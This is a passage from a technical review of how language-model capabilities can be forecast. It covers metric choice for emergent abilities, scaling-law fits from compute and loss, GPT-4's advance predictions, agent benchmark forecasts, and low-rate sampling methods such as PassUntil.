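### Smooth afterwards, predictable beforehand

A curve that looks smooth once all the models are plotted may still have been hard to forecast. The GPT-3 experiment plotted four models together. Testing predictability would have meant fitting a curve to the three smaller models and comparing its forecast with the largest model's result. The forecaster would also have to choose the metric in advance, since someone who can try 39 metrics afterwards will probably find one that gives a smooth curve.

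Even a good forecast of *p* can give a poor forecast of exact-match accuracy. Suppose a forecaster expects *p* to be 0.90, give or take 0.03. Exact-match accuracy on a ten-token answer could then be anywhere from 25% to 48%.

A smooth improvement can also be fast. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest models. If accuracy is *p*^*L*, the loss per answer token must have fallen by a factor of about eleven, whatever the length of the answer. For a four-token answer, *p* rose from 0.53 to 0.95. The pretraining loss falls far more slowly over such a range. So under the formula, exact match exaggerates how suddenly the ability arrived, but the model also got much better at these sums from one size to the next.

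The outcome that matters may itself be all-or-nothing. A password with one wrong character doesn't work, for example. Exact match is the right metric for whether a model can do such a task unaided, and a different metric would measure something else. Token edit distance can still serve as a precursor, but the forecaster then needs a reliable way to convert it into the probability of a fully correct answer.

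Partial credit can also measure something other than the ability in question. A model that adds each column of digits but never carries would answer 2,347 + 1,525 with 3,862 instead of 3,872. Three of the four digits are right, and the model could improve its per-digit accuracy over many such sums without learning to carry.

The independence assumption matters most for longer answers. If a model gets 90% of tokens right in ten-token answers and its errors are independent, 35% of its answers are fully correct. With the same per-token accuracy, 90% are fully correct if all the errors fall in one tenth of the answers, and none are if every answer contains exactly one error. Per-token accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine exact match.

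### Wrong options on multiple-choice tests

A follow-up paper with a larger team asked where the link to scale gets lost on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, took five model families and a dozen common benchmarks and followed the calculation of the score step by step:

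1. Take the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert this into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability on all the available options, so that the options' shares add up to one.
4. Give a point if the correct option has the largest share.

At each step, they calculated how strongly each question's score correlated with training compute across the models of a family. On a science test called ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step left the ordering of the models unchanged, so rank correlations stayed the same. The third step cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and the fourth reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

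Scores start to become harder to predict at the third step, because they then depend on the probabilities of the wrong options too. Suppose a model puts a probability of 0.4 on the correct answer to a question with four options. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model gets the question right. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it gets the question wrong. Predicting the 0.4 exactly is therefore not enough to predict the score.

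These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, since moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is likely enough to be chosen over the correct answer. The paper found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the incorrect ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

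This finding changes the advice of the 2023 paper. Switching to the Brier score, which is calculated after the third step, had removed LaMDA's jumps, but here it did not restore the lost correlation. A metric can therefore be continuous and still depend only weakly on scale. The experiment measured correlations, which are a weaker test than forecasting the performance of an unseen model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate these trends accurately.

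### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied most directly to the metric argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight of the datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which contain multiple-choice exam questions, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

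Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics to check whether the scoring rule caused the jump. The probability given to the correct answer also stayed flat until the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement was not evidence of ability. On a four-option test where each option is correct equally often, a model that puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% has a better score, 0.75, although neither has learnt anything about the questions. Du and colleagues conclude that only scores below 0.75 count as progress.

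They make the same objection to the LaMDA result. They suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model beat random guessing on the four tasks shown. The smooth Brier curve would then mostly reflect models becoming less overconfident, and the ability would still have appeared only at the largest scale.

The reply is strong on the two exam benchmarks but does not cover the word problems, for which the paper reports only exact match. Performance also climbed gradually after 2.2, so the change there was more of a bend than a jump. A bend is still hard to forecast, because its location can't be predicted from the flat part before it.

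Among these models, size made little difference to performance once loss was taken into account. But a developer using different training text or another tokeniser cannot treat a loss of 2.2 as the warning threshold, and even the original developer could find the threshold only by training models past it.

### Opposite trends that cancel

A flat average score may also hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, evaluated 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks and sorted the questions by difficulty. As scale increased, performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell and then rose again. Below a certain scale, the two trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score hardly changed. It began to rise sharply at about the scale where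 performance on the easy questions started its second rise.

One of the hard questions shows how a model can get worse before it gets better. It asks which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics, and the correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave that option an average probability of 18%, which is below chance, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". A model may have to learn some physics before the question can mislead it, and may answer correctly only once it also learns to handle the negation.

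Some of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. A question counted as hard if the models below the takeoff point had a low average score on it. Suppose the smallest models guess on everything, and slightly larger ones develop arbitrary preferences among the options. Questions on which those preferences happened to be wrong would then end up in the hard group, and scores in that group would fall with scale even if its questions were no harder than the rest.

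Wu and Lo also used the two trends to make a forecast. Using only models below the takeoff point, they fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, averaged them, and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU this method predicted the coming rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. This test is closer to a real forecast than rescoring old results. However, they located the takeoff point by eye from the full data and chose the curve types after seeing the shapes of the trends, which someone forecasting before the rise could not have done.

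Their results are also relevant to the dispute between Schaeffer and Du. Under a continuous score, performance improved smoothly on Persian question answering but still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, this score groups all the wrong options together, so it doesn't reward a model for spreading probability evenly among them.

### What a single metric can forecast

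These experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models much weaker than today's. Later work has confirmed the core of the metric argument but found that it doesn't explain every jump. *Finite Certificates* reports that trained models improve abruptly on items where several fields must all be right, but gradually on single-field items, as the formula for exact match predicts. Berti and colleagues conclude in their survey that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. The jumps that remain include cases where training runs that differ only in their random seed split into two groups.

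*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked continuous statistics of language during training, such as word length and vocabulary, and found that several shifted abruptly at the same time. Because these statistics have no pass mark, this is evidence against the idea that only thresholded metrics can jump. However, the finding concerns changes during training in small models, and a shift in vocabulary is not the same as a new ability on a task.

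*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a shift in the debate from whether a metric is continuous to how it compares with a relevant baseline. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that, before calling an ability emergent, researchers use a continuous score where possible, separate the questions by difficulty, vary the prompts, remove the solved examples, and look for internal signs of progress before the jump.

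A flat exact-match score near zero is weak evidence that an ability is far away. If errors were independent, a model with a per-token probability of success of *p* = 0.5 and one with *p* = 0.7 would both score below 3% on ten-token answers, yet the second is much closer to success. A developer who watches only exact match could miss most of the available warning. Per-token probability is a better precursor for such tasks because it starts rising earlier.

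A forecast of the smooth metric still does not determine when the event will happen. Suppose the event is that a model gets at least half of all ten-token answers fully right. If errors are independent, per-token accuracy *p* must reach about 0.93. If all the errors fall in the same answers, 0.50 is enough, and if they are spread as widely as possible, the model needs 0.95. To turn the smooth metric into an event probability, forecasters therefore also have to know how errors cluster on that task. They can measure this on shorter answers or smaller models, but then have to assume that the pattern will hold for longer answers or the larger model.

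## Extrapolating task scores from compute, loss and other benchmarks

Before a large training run starts, its developer knows roughly how much compute it will use and can predict its final loss fairly well. Forecasters usually predict a task score by fitting curves that relate smaller models' scores to their compute and loss. These forecasts are often accurate to within a few percentage points when the smaller models already do better than guessing. When the smaller models score no better than guessing, many different curves fit the same data and can give completely different predictions for the large model.

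### From compute to loss to score

The standard approach has two stages. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report that Meta used a version of it for Llama 3. In outline, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. Train several small models on one recipe and record the compute *C*, the loss *L* and the task score of each.
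2. Fit a curve for the loss, usually *L*(*C*) = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*, where *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve for the score, such as score = *g* + (*u* − *g*)/(1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *m*))). Here *g* is the score from guessing, *u* the ceiling, *m* the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and *k* its steepness.
4. Put the planned compute into the first curve, and the loss that comes out into the second.

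To predict Llama 3's benchmark scores, Meta used the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions instead of the general pretraining loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a similar method in which the small models used for the forecast together need about 1% of the target model's compute.

Everything depends on whether the small models reveal the shape of the S-curve. Suppose a developer has trained models with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs and wants to forecast a four-option test at 10²⁴. Let the loss follow the made-up formula from the GPT-3 example, *L* = 3.0 × (*C*/10²⁰)^(−0.05), so that it falls from 3.0 to 2.38 over the three small models and reaches 1.89 in the large one. With *g* = 25% and *k* = 10, three possible curves give these scores:

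| Curve | Midpoint | Ceiling | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²⁴ (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 90% | 25.0% | 25.1% | 26.4% | 73% |
| B | 1.8 | 90% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.2% | 43% |
| C | 2.0 | 60% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 51% |

On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The curves never differ by more than 1.2 points on the models the developer has trained, so those scores can't show which curve is right. For the large model, the curves differ by 30 points. If the capability event is getting at least half the questions right, curve A predicts a score well above half, C just above half, and B below half. To give a probability for the event, a forecaster must judge how plausible each midpoint and ceiling is, which requires evidence from other tasks or model families.

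One more run at 10²³ FLOPs would help a great deal in choosing between the three curves, because they predict 40%, 27% and 33% there. But that run would use a tenth as much compute as the final one, and the forecast would then extrapolate over only a factor of 10 in compute instead of 100.

Errors in the predicted loss also affect the forecast score. If the predicted loss is 1% too high, curve A's forecast drops by 2.4 points. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) made several independent fits of a loss curve, each from 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but diverged further out, because their estimates of the irreducible loss *c* varied widely. Tuning mattered even more, since no scaling law was visible when the researchers tried only 4 or 16 settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate at each model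 size. They needed 256 to get an accurate one.

Krajewski and colleagues argue for skipping the middle step, since each stage adds error. They fit accuracy directly to compute with −log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α, where *Q* is the accuracy after subtracting the score expected from guessing and rescaling to run from 0 to 1. Using models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, they predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, but 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They found that the direct fit extrapolated better than the two-stage one.

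However, they fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. All three small models in the invented example would be excluded. The method can therefore forecast how much an ability will improve once it is visible, but it has no data to fit before then.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of the same problem. It uses Delphi, an open series of models trained with one recipe, whose GSM8K scores stay at the noise floor until about 10²² FLOPs. The largest model, at 10²³ FLOPs, gets 25.9% right. A standard S-curve fitted to the scores of models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs underpredicted its score by 13 points. Extending the fit to models with up to 10²² FLOPs, a hundred times more compute, only reduced the error to 12 points, because nearly all the added scores were also close to zero.

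Forecasts also vary in how far they can extrapolate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted the pass rate of Pythia-12B, an open model trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, from checkpoints trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, and unreliable otherwise. This result comes from one model family on one benchmark, so it is a rough guide at best.

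### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early public example of an advance prediction. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate.

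OpenAI also predicted a task score. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−mean log(pass rate) = α*C*^(−*k*).

OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before the run. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one whose curve the report shows. Predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

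This is a serious test because the prediction had a long lead and was fixed in advance. But it covers only problems that the small models could sometimes solve, because the logarithm of a pass rate of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. Sampling that heavily makes even very low pass rates usable.

The average of the logarithms also differs from the average pass rate. If a model passes one problem 1% of the time and another 81% of the time, its average pass rate is 41%, but the mean log corresponds to the geometric mean, which is 9%. To predict how many problems the model will solve, a developer has to convert the mean log into an average pass rate, which requires knowing how pass rates are distributed across the problems.

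The report gives Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of its outcome. Among the earlier models that OpenAI tested, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Averages and capability dimensions

Outside researchers rarely have a series of models trained with the same recipe, so they pool results from many developers' models. David Owen did this in 2024 with BIG-bench scores. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), he found that compute predicts aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks.

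Averaging explains much of the difference. If forecasts for 100 tasks each miss by about 15 points in random directions, the forecast for their average misses by about 1.5. In practice, tasks share some of the error, so less of it cancels. A safety team usually cares about one ability, such as finding a software vulnerability, and so doesn't benefit from averaging across tasks.

Models from different developers also turn compute into ability at different rates. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by replacing compute with the models' scores on common benchmarks. They collected 77 base models from 21 families and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variation between models. The first sum, a kind of general ability, accounted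 for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

Call a model's position on these dimensions *S*. Their method assumes two relationships:

log-odds of success on the new task = *β* · *S* + *α*

*S* = *θ* log *C* + *ν*, with separate values of *θ* and *ν* for each family.

All families share the top line, so a forecaster can fit it to every model at once. She may then have fifty points instead of five over several orders of magnitude of compute, and a rise that looked like a jump can turn out to be a steep S-curve. In the terms used earlier, *β* · *S* + *α* is a single metric built from many precursors by a fixed formula.

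Ruan and colleagues tested this on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. By default, they fitted the curve to the 47 models with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, the compute of Llama-2-7B, and tested it on the 30 models above that. Many of the 47 models were already nearly perfect at the two arithmetic tasks, which made the forecast trivial. For those tasks, they cut the limit to a quarter of its default and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks that define *S*. With these limits, the curves predicted the stronger models' scores well, and much better than compute alone did.

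With the default compute limit, the fit for arithmetic plainly included models past the threshold. After the change, the paper describes the fitted models as performing poorly, often only slightly above random. But the limit applies to compute rather than the score, so the fit could still include an efficient small model that was already good at a task. Performance slightly above random is also very different from random performance, as the three S-curves in the invented example show. A few models a little way up the slope can determine the curve's midpoint when models on the flat part can't. The result is good evidence that forecasters can predict some supposedly emergent abilities from their first traces, but not that they could do so before any model had shown a trace.

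Two tests make the result more credible. The researchers fixed their formulas in May 2024, checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and report that the predictions held up. After leaving out the top 10% of models, they also predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on a benchmark of agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools.

But much of this is predicting scores on one test from scores on others. Pimpale and colleagues point out that to place a new model family on the dimensions, someone has to train at least some of its models and test them on the common benchmarks. A prediction from the finished model's scores comes too late for a company deciding whether to add safeguards before training, though it may still save the company an expensive test.

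### How often tasks follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had concluded that models scale reliably on such tasks. Scores lay close to a straight line on only 18 tasks (39%), after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, the score got worse as the loss improved, alternately rose and fell, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or had what the paper calls a breakthrough, a steep rise that an S-curve fits better than a line.

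The remaining 61% is therefore a poor estimate of how many tasks improve abruptly. Some of those tasks are merely noisy, and the two-stage method can fit the breakthrough tasks once their rise has begun. It does mean that a forecaster who picks a familiar benchmark and assumes a straight line will be wrong more often than right, at least for models like these.

Small changes in set-up also changed the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the results with those of another study that shared ten tasks and some of the training text, and found that the results differed on three of the tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the model architecture, the prompts and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend, which Lourie,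 Hu and Cho attribute to its models covering too narrow a range of losses.

The text researchers use to measure loss can change how models compare. At the same loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama corpus looked better at answering questions in conversation than models trained on the C4 corpus. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

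These are small models, and better methods may reduce some of the irregularity. For now, a developer can't assume that a loss-to-score curve from someone else's paper will hold for her own models. She has to check it on them, and the range of losses she most needs to check may be one they haven't reached.

### Whether equal loss means equal ability

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at various points in training) to see what alters the relationship between general loss and loss on test questions. Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially. Changing the model's size, tokenizer or training settings had little effect, as did switching from a transformer, the standard architecture, to Mamba, which processes text quite differently.

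*Small-Scale Experiments* uses the term "perplexity–capability correspondence" for the idea that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal perplexity. If this holds, loss is close to an ideal single metric for such models, because also knowing their size or architecture would not improve the forecast.

The evidence is narrower than the name suggests, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer to test questions, not whether the model got the question right. In their experiments, a Mamba model's loss on ARC-Challenge, a science test, followed the fitted curve closely while its accuracy never rose above chance. As the work on wrong answer options showed, loss and accuracy do not always move together. *Small-Scale Experiments* plots accuracy against loss for two architectures and finds that all the points fall on a common trend,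 but it chose tasks on which small models already show a signal. It otherwise assumes that loss and accuracy correspond. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a counterexample from 2023, in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially in task performance.

Even if the correspondence were exact, so that all models trained on the same data had the same task score at a given loss, the score at a loss of 2.3 would not be enough to predict the score at 1.9. This was the case for the exam benchmarks with a threshold near 2.2.

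So the correspondence removes some uncertainty about which models are comparable, but it doesn't help predict where an abrupt rise will occur. Lourie, Cho and colleagues instead recommend it for researchers who want to improve a model and don't need to know what it will be able to do. These researchers can choose the design that reaches any given loss with the least compute.

### Learning the curves from other training runs

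If no simple formula fits every task, a forecaster can learn from examples how scores tend to develop. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuNeu, a small neural network trained to do this. Its examples came from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks at many checkpoints.

NeuNeu forecasts task scores for the last 80% of a new run from the scores over the first 20% and the probability that the model being trained gives to each of about 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. A conventional fit averages those probabilities into one loss, but two models with the same loss can differ in which tokens they predict well.

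NeuNeu's mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves fitted to each task, even though Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage by using the true future loss instead of a predicted one. NeuNeu also worked on larger models, and on an architecture and 13 tasks that were not in its training data. When predicting which of two runs would end with the better score, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the logistic curves. It also gives a range for each forecast. The ranges meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 77.6%, so they were fairly well calibrated on average.

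This is the strongest evidence here that combining precursors helps. A version of the network given only past scores achieved about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curves, and adding token probabilities provided the remaining 10%.

That split is a problem for predicting tasks whose scores rise suddenly. While a score stays at chance, its history, the input that contributes most, contains almost no information. The token probabilities might contain an earlier sign, but the paper reports no separate result for tasks with a sudden rise. The mean error of 1.99 points doesn't show whether such rises were predicted, because a forecaster who missed one by 30 points on a single task out of 66 and was wrong by 1.56 points on each of the others would have the same mean error.

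Many of the scores also change very little. On SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, always guessing the average from past runs gives an error of only 2.4 points. All 66 tasks are classification tasks, so none involves writing programs or carrying out long jobs. Since NeuNeu needs data from the first fifth of the run, its forecasts extend at most a factor of five in compute, compared with a factor of a thousand or more for the GPT-4 forecasts.

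### Forecasting agents for early 2026

Outsiders know the release date of most frontier models, but not the loss or the compute. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast the best score that any model will reach on a benchmark. Each method starts from either training compute or release date. It then either predicts the score directly with an S-curve, or first predicts a general measure of ability with a straight line and converts that into a score. The measure is either PC-1, the general ability dimension from the method of Ruan and colleagues, or Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers on the website Chatbot Arena.

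They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks by backtesting, which means fitting each method to older models and checking it on newer ones. The typical errors (root mean square) for the best models, in percentage points, were:

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

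A middle step improved forecasts that started from the date, whereas Krajewski and colleagues found the opposite for forecasts from compute within one training recipe. The two results are compatible because compute already orders a controlled series of models well, so another step mostly adds error. Across companies, a general measure reflects differences in method that neither date nor compute captures. The ranking in the table is uncertain because few models are ever the best of their time. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

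Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo to forecast three benchmarks for agents. They chose Elo over the slightly more accurate PC-1 because nearly every public frontier model has a rating. For January 2026 they predicted:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Simple agent | Best public agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixes real software bugs | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | solves computer security challenges | 55% | 66% |
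| RE-Bench | does machine-learning research engineering | 0.73 (human expert = 1) | no forecast |

The last two columns differ only in elicitation. The simple agent had a few basic tools and a limit of 50 messages. The best public agents used prompts, tools and retries that their builders had tuned to the benchmark. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the simple agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified and the best public agent solved 62%.

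This complicates any comparison with the scores developers later published. A tuned agent's result in early 2026 can be used to test only the 87% forecast, because the 54% forecast describes what newer models would do in the same plain set-up. Compared with a tuned agent's score, the 54% forecast would look far too low even if it was exactly right. Pimpale and colleagues did expect their forecasts to be too low, because their data came almost entirely from models that did not reason at length before answering.

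They also forecast when models would reach particular scores, which are closer to capability events. Their best guess for 90% on SWE-bench Verified with strong elicitation was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching the human expert on RE-Bench, it was December 2026, with a much wider interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They obtained these intervals by resampling the models in their data and refitting. The intervals therefore account for chance in which models existed, but not for the possibility that the S-curve is the wrong shape or that developers change how they train.

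These forecasts all concern abilities that were already detectable. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had already risen considerably when the forecasts were made, and the open question was how fast they would keep rising.

Faults in a benchmark can distort both the forecast and the result. The S-curves for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume that a perfect score is possible. But Krajewski and colleagues note that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions, and Lourie, Hu and Cho had to drop a task from their analysis because one version of the testing software had the wrong answers. If the grading rejected every correct solution to 10% of the problems, the highest possible score would be 90%, and a model that scored 87% would have solved nearly all the sound problems.

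If test questions leak into the training data, a model's score can rise because it has seen the answers. A forecast of that score can then come true even if the model lacks the ability the test was supposed to measure. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data and left the benchmark out of its report.

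## Measuring a capability before it becomes visible

Fitting a curve works only once some models' scores have started to rise. If every available model still scores at chance, a forecaster needs more information about those models, which she can get by sampling many more answers from them, fine-tuning them on the task, or testing them on related tasks they can already partly do.

### What a score of zero rules out

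Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts on average. In a test of 100 attempts, the chance that it never succeeds is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, so the test will almost always give the same result as it would for a model that can't solve the problem at all. Even with 10,000 attempts, there is a 37% chance of no successes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires about 30,000 attempts.

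If a model fails all *n* independent attempts at a task, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average has fifty times the success rate of one that succeeds once in 10,000, yet it still scores zero on 61% of 100-attempt tests.

Success rates this low can matter if a user can make many attempts and recognise a success. With 10,000 attempts, the first model has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once. Low rates also matter to forecasters as precursors, because they may rise steadily long before an ordinary test detects anything.

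### Sampling until an answer passes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which estimates a model's success rate on a problem by sampling and checking answers one at a time until *r* are correct. If that takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. The researchers set *r* to 1 or 2 and gave up on a problem after about 100,000 attempts. Sampling avoids calculating the success rate from token probabilities, which is hard when a problem has many correct answers.

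The estimate *r*/*K* is the most likely rate given the data, but with few successes it is too high on average. With *r* = 1 and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, 1/*K* averages about 9 in 10,000, because an occasional early success gives an estimate that is far too high. The median estimate is much closer to the true rate, at about 1.4 in 10,000. Waiting for more successes reduces the bias but requires more samples.

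To forecast a larger model, Hu and colleagues assume that the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*, and that a good enough model would always get the answer right. Multiplying the token probabilities then gives a success rate of

*P*(*N*) = exp(−*cN*^(−*α*)).

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line, ln(−ln *P*) = ln *c* − *α* ln *N*. OpenAI used essentially the same formula for GPT-4's programming score, but PassUntil can measure *P* for much weaker models.

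The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They predicted the largest model's success rates from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In one version of the forecast, they fitted a single line to the average success rate on a test. In the other, they fitted a curve to each problem and used the loss on the correct answer to help with problems the small models almost never solved.

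| Test (training data) | Actual rate | One line per test | One curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (mixed) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding (mixed) | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (mixed) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's abstract highlights an error of 0.05% on HumanEval, relative to the actual rate. That is the best of four results, and the same method's other relative errors were about 3%, 2% and 19%. These are still good forecasts of rates that an ordinary test would barely detect. But even the largest model usually failed, so the experiment doesn't test whether the formula can predict the scale at which a model succeeds most of the time.

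The forecast also covered only a small increase in scale. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so the 2.4-billion model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the 1.5-billion one. And the forecast is a point estimate. A predicted rate of 6% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, not the chance that the larger model will meet a criterion such as a 5% success rate. To estimate the second probability, a forecaster would need to know how large the method's errors usually are, and four results are too few to show this.

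Some tasks did not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, success rates rose faster and faster relative to the predicted line. They call this "accelerated emergence". On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so some data points were missing.

The researchers show mathematically that if each step follows the formula, having to get several steps right can't explain the acceleration. The hardest step would eventually limit the model's performance, so progress would slow relative to the line. They suggest instead that a network may contain several circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation) that can solve the task, and that one that starts out worse may improve faster with scale.

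An invented example shows how a second circuit could mislead a forecaster. Let *N* be the number of parameters in billions. One circuit succeeds with probability exp(−6*N*^(−0.2)) and another with probability exp(−12/*N*). At one billion parameters, the first succeeds 0.25% of the time and the second about six times in a million, so measurements up to that size reveal only the first. Extrapolating them to ten billion parameters gives a success rate of 2.3%, but the second circuit would succeed 30% of the time at that size. Hu and colleagues found that a two-circuit curve fitted their data better than a straight line, but they fitted it afterwards and did not use it to forecast. They describe their support for the two-circuit explanation as superficial.

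PassUntil also needs a task on which guessing almost never works. On a four-option test, a model guessing at random gets a question right after about four attempts, which hides any small improvement.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) predict pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, from far fewer than *k* attempts per problem. The average success rate is not enough for this. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems will solve about 63 of them within 100 attempts at each. A model that always solves one of the problems and can never solve the rest has the same average but will solve only one.

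The method therefore estimates how success rates are spread across problems. It fits a curve to the observed counts of successes, under the assumption that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It also uses most of the attempts on the hardest problems, because those determine how pass@*k* grows when *k* is large. In the paper's tests, predictions from a total of 10,000 attempts across a whole dataset were much closer to the truth than those of earlier methods.

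This method forecasts what the same model will do with more attempts, so by itself it gives no advance warning of what larger models will do. It also assumes that attempts are independent and that every problem has some chance of success, so it can't distinguish a very rare ability from an absent one.

### Moving the threshold with fine-tuning

A model that fails a task when it sees only a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on hundreds of them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuned models also score near chance until their pretraining loss falls below a threshold, but this threshold is at a higher loss, so weaker models can reach it. More fine-tuning data raises the threshold further.

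The researchers describe the score of a model with loss *L* as

score = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

The score stays at *B* while the loss is above *E*, and then rises in a straight line with slope *A*. The threshold *E* depends on *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples, through what they call an emergence law:

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*.

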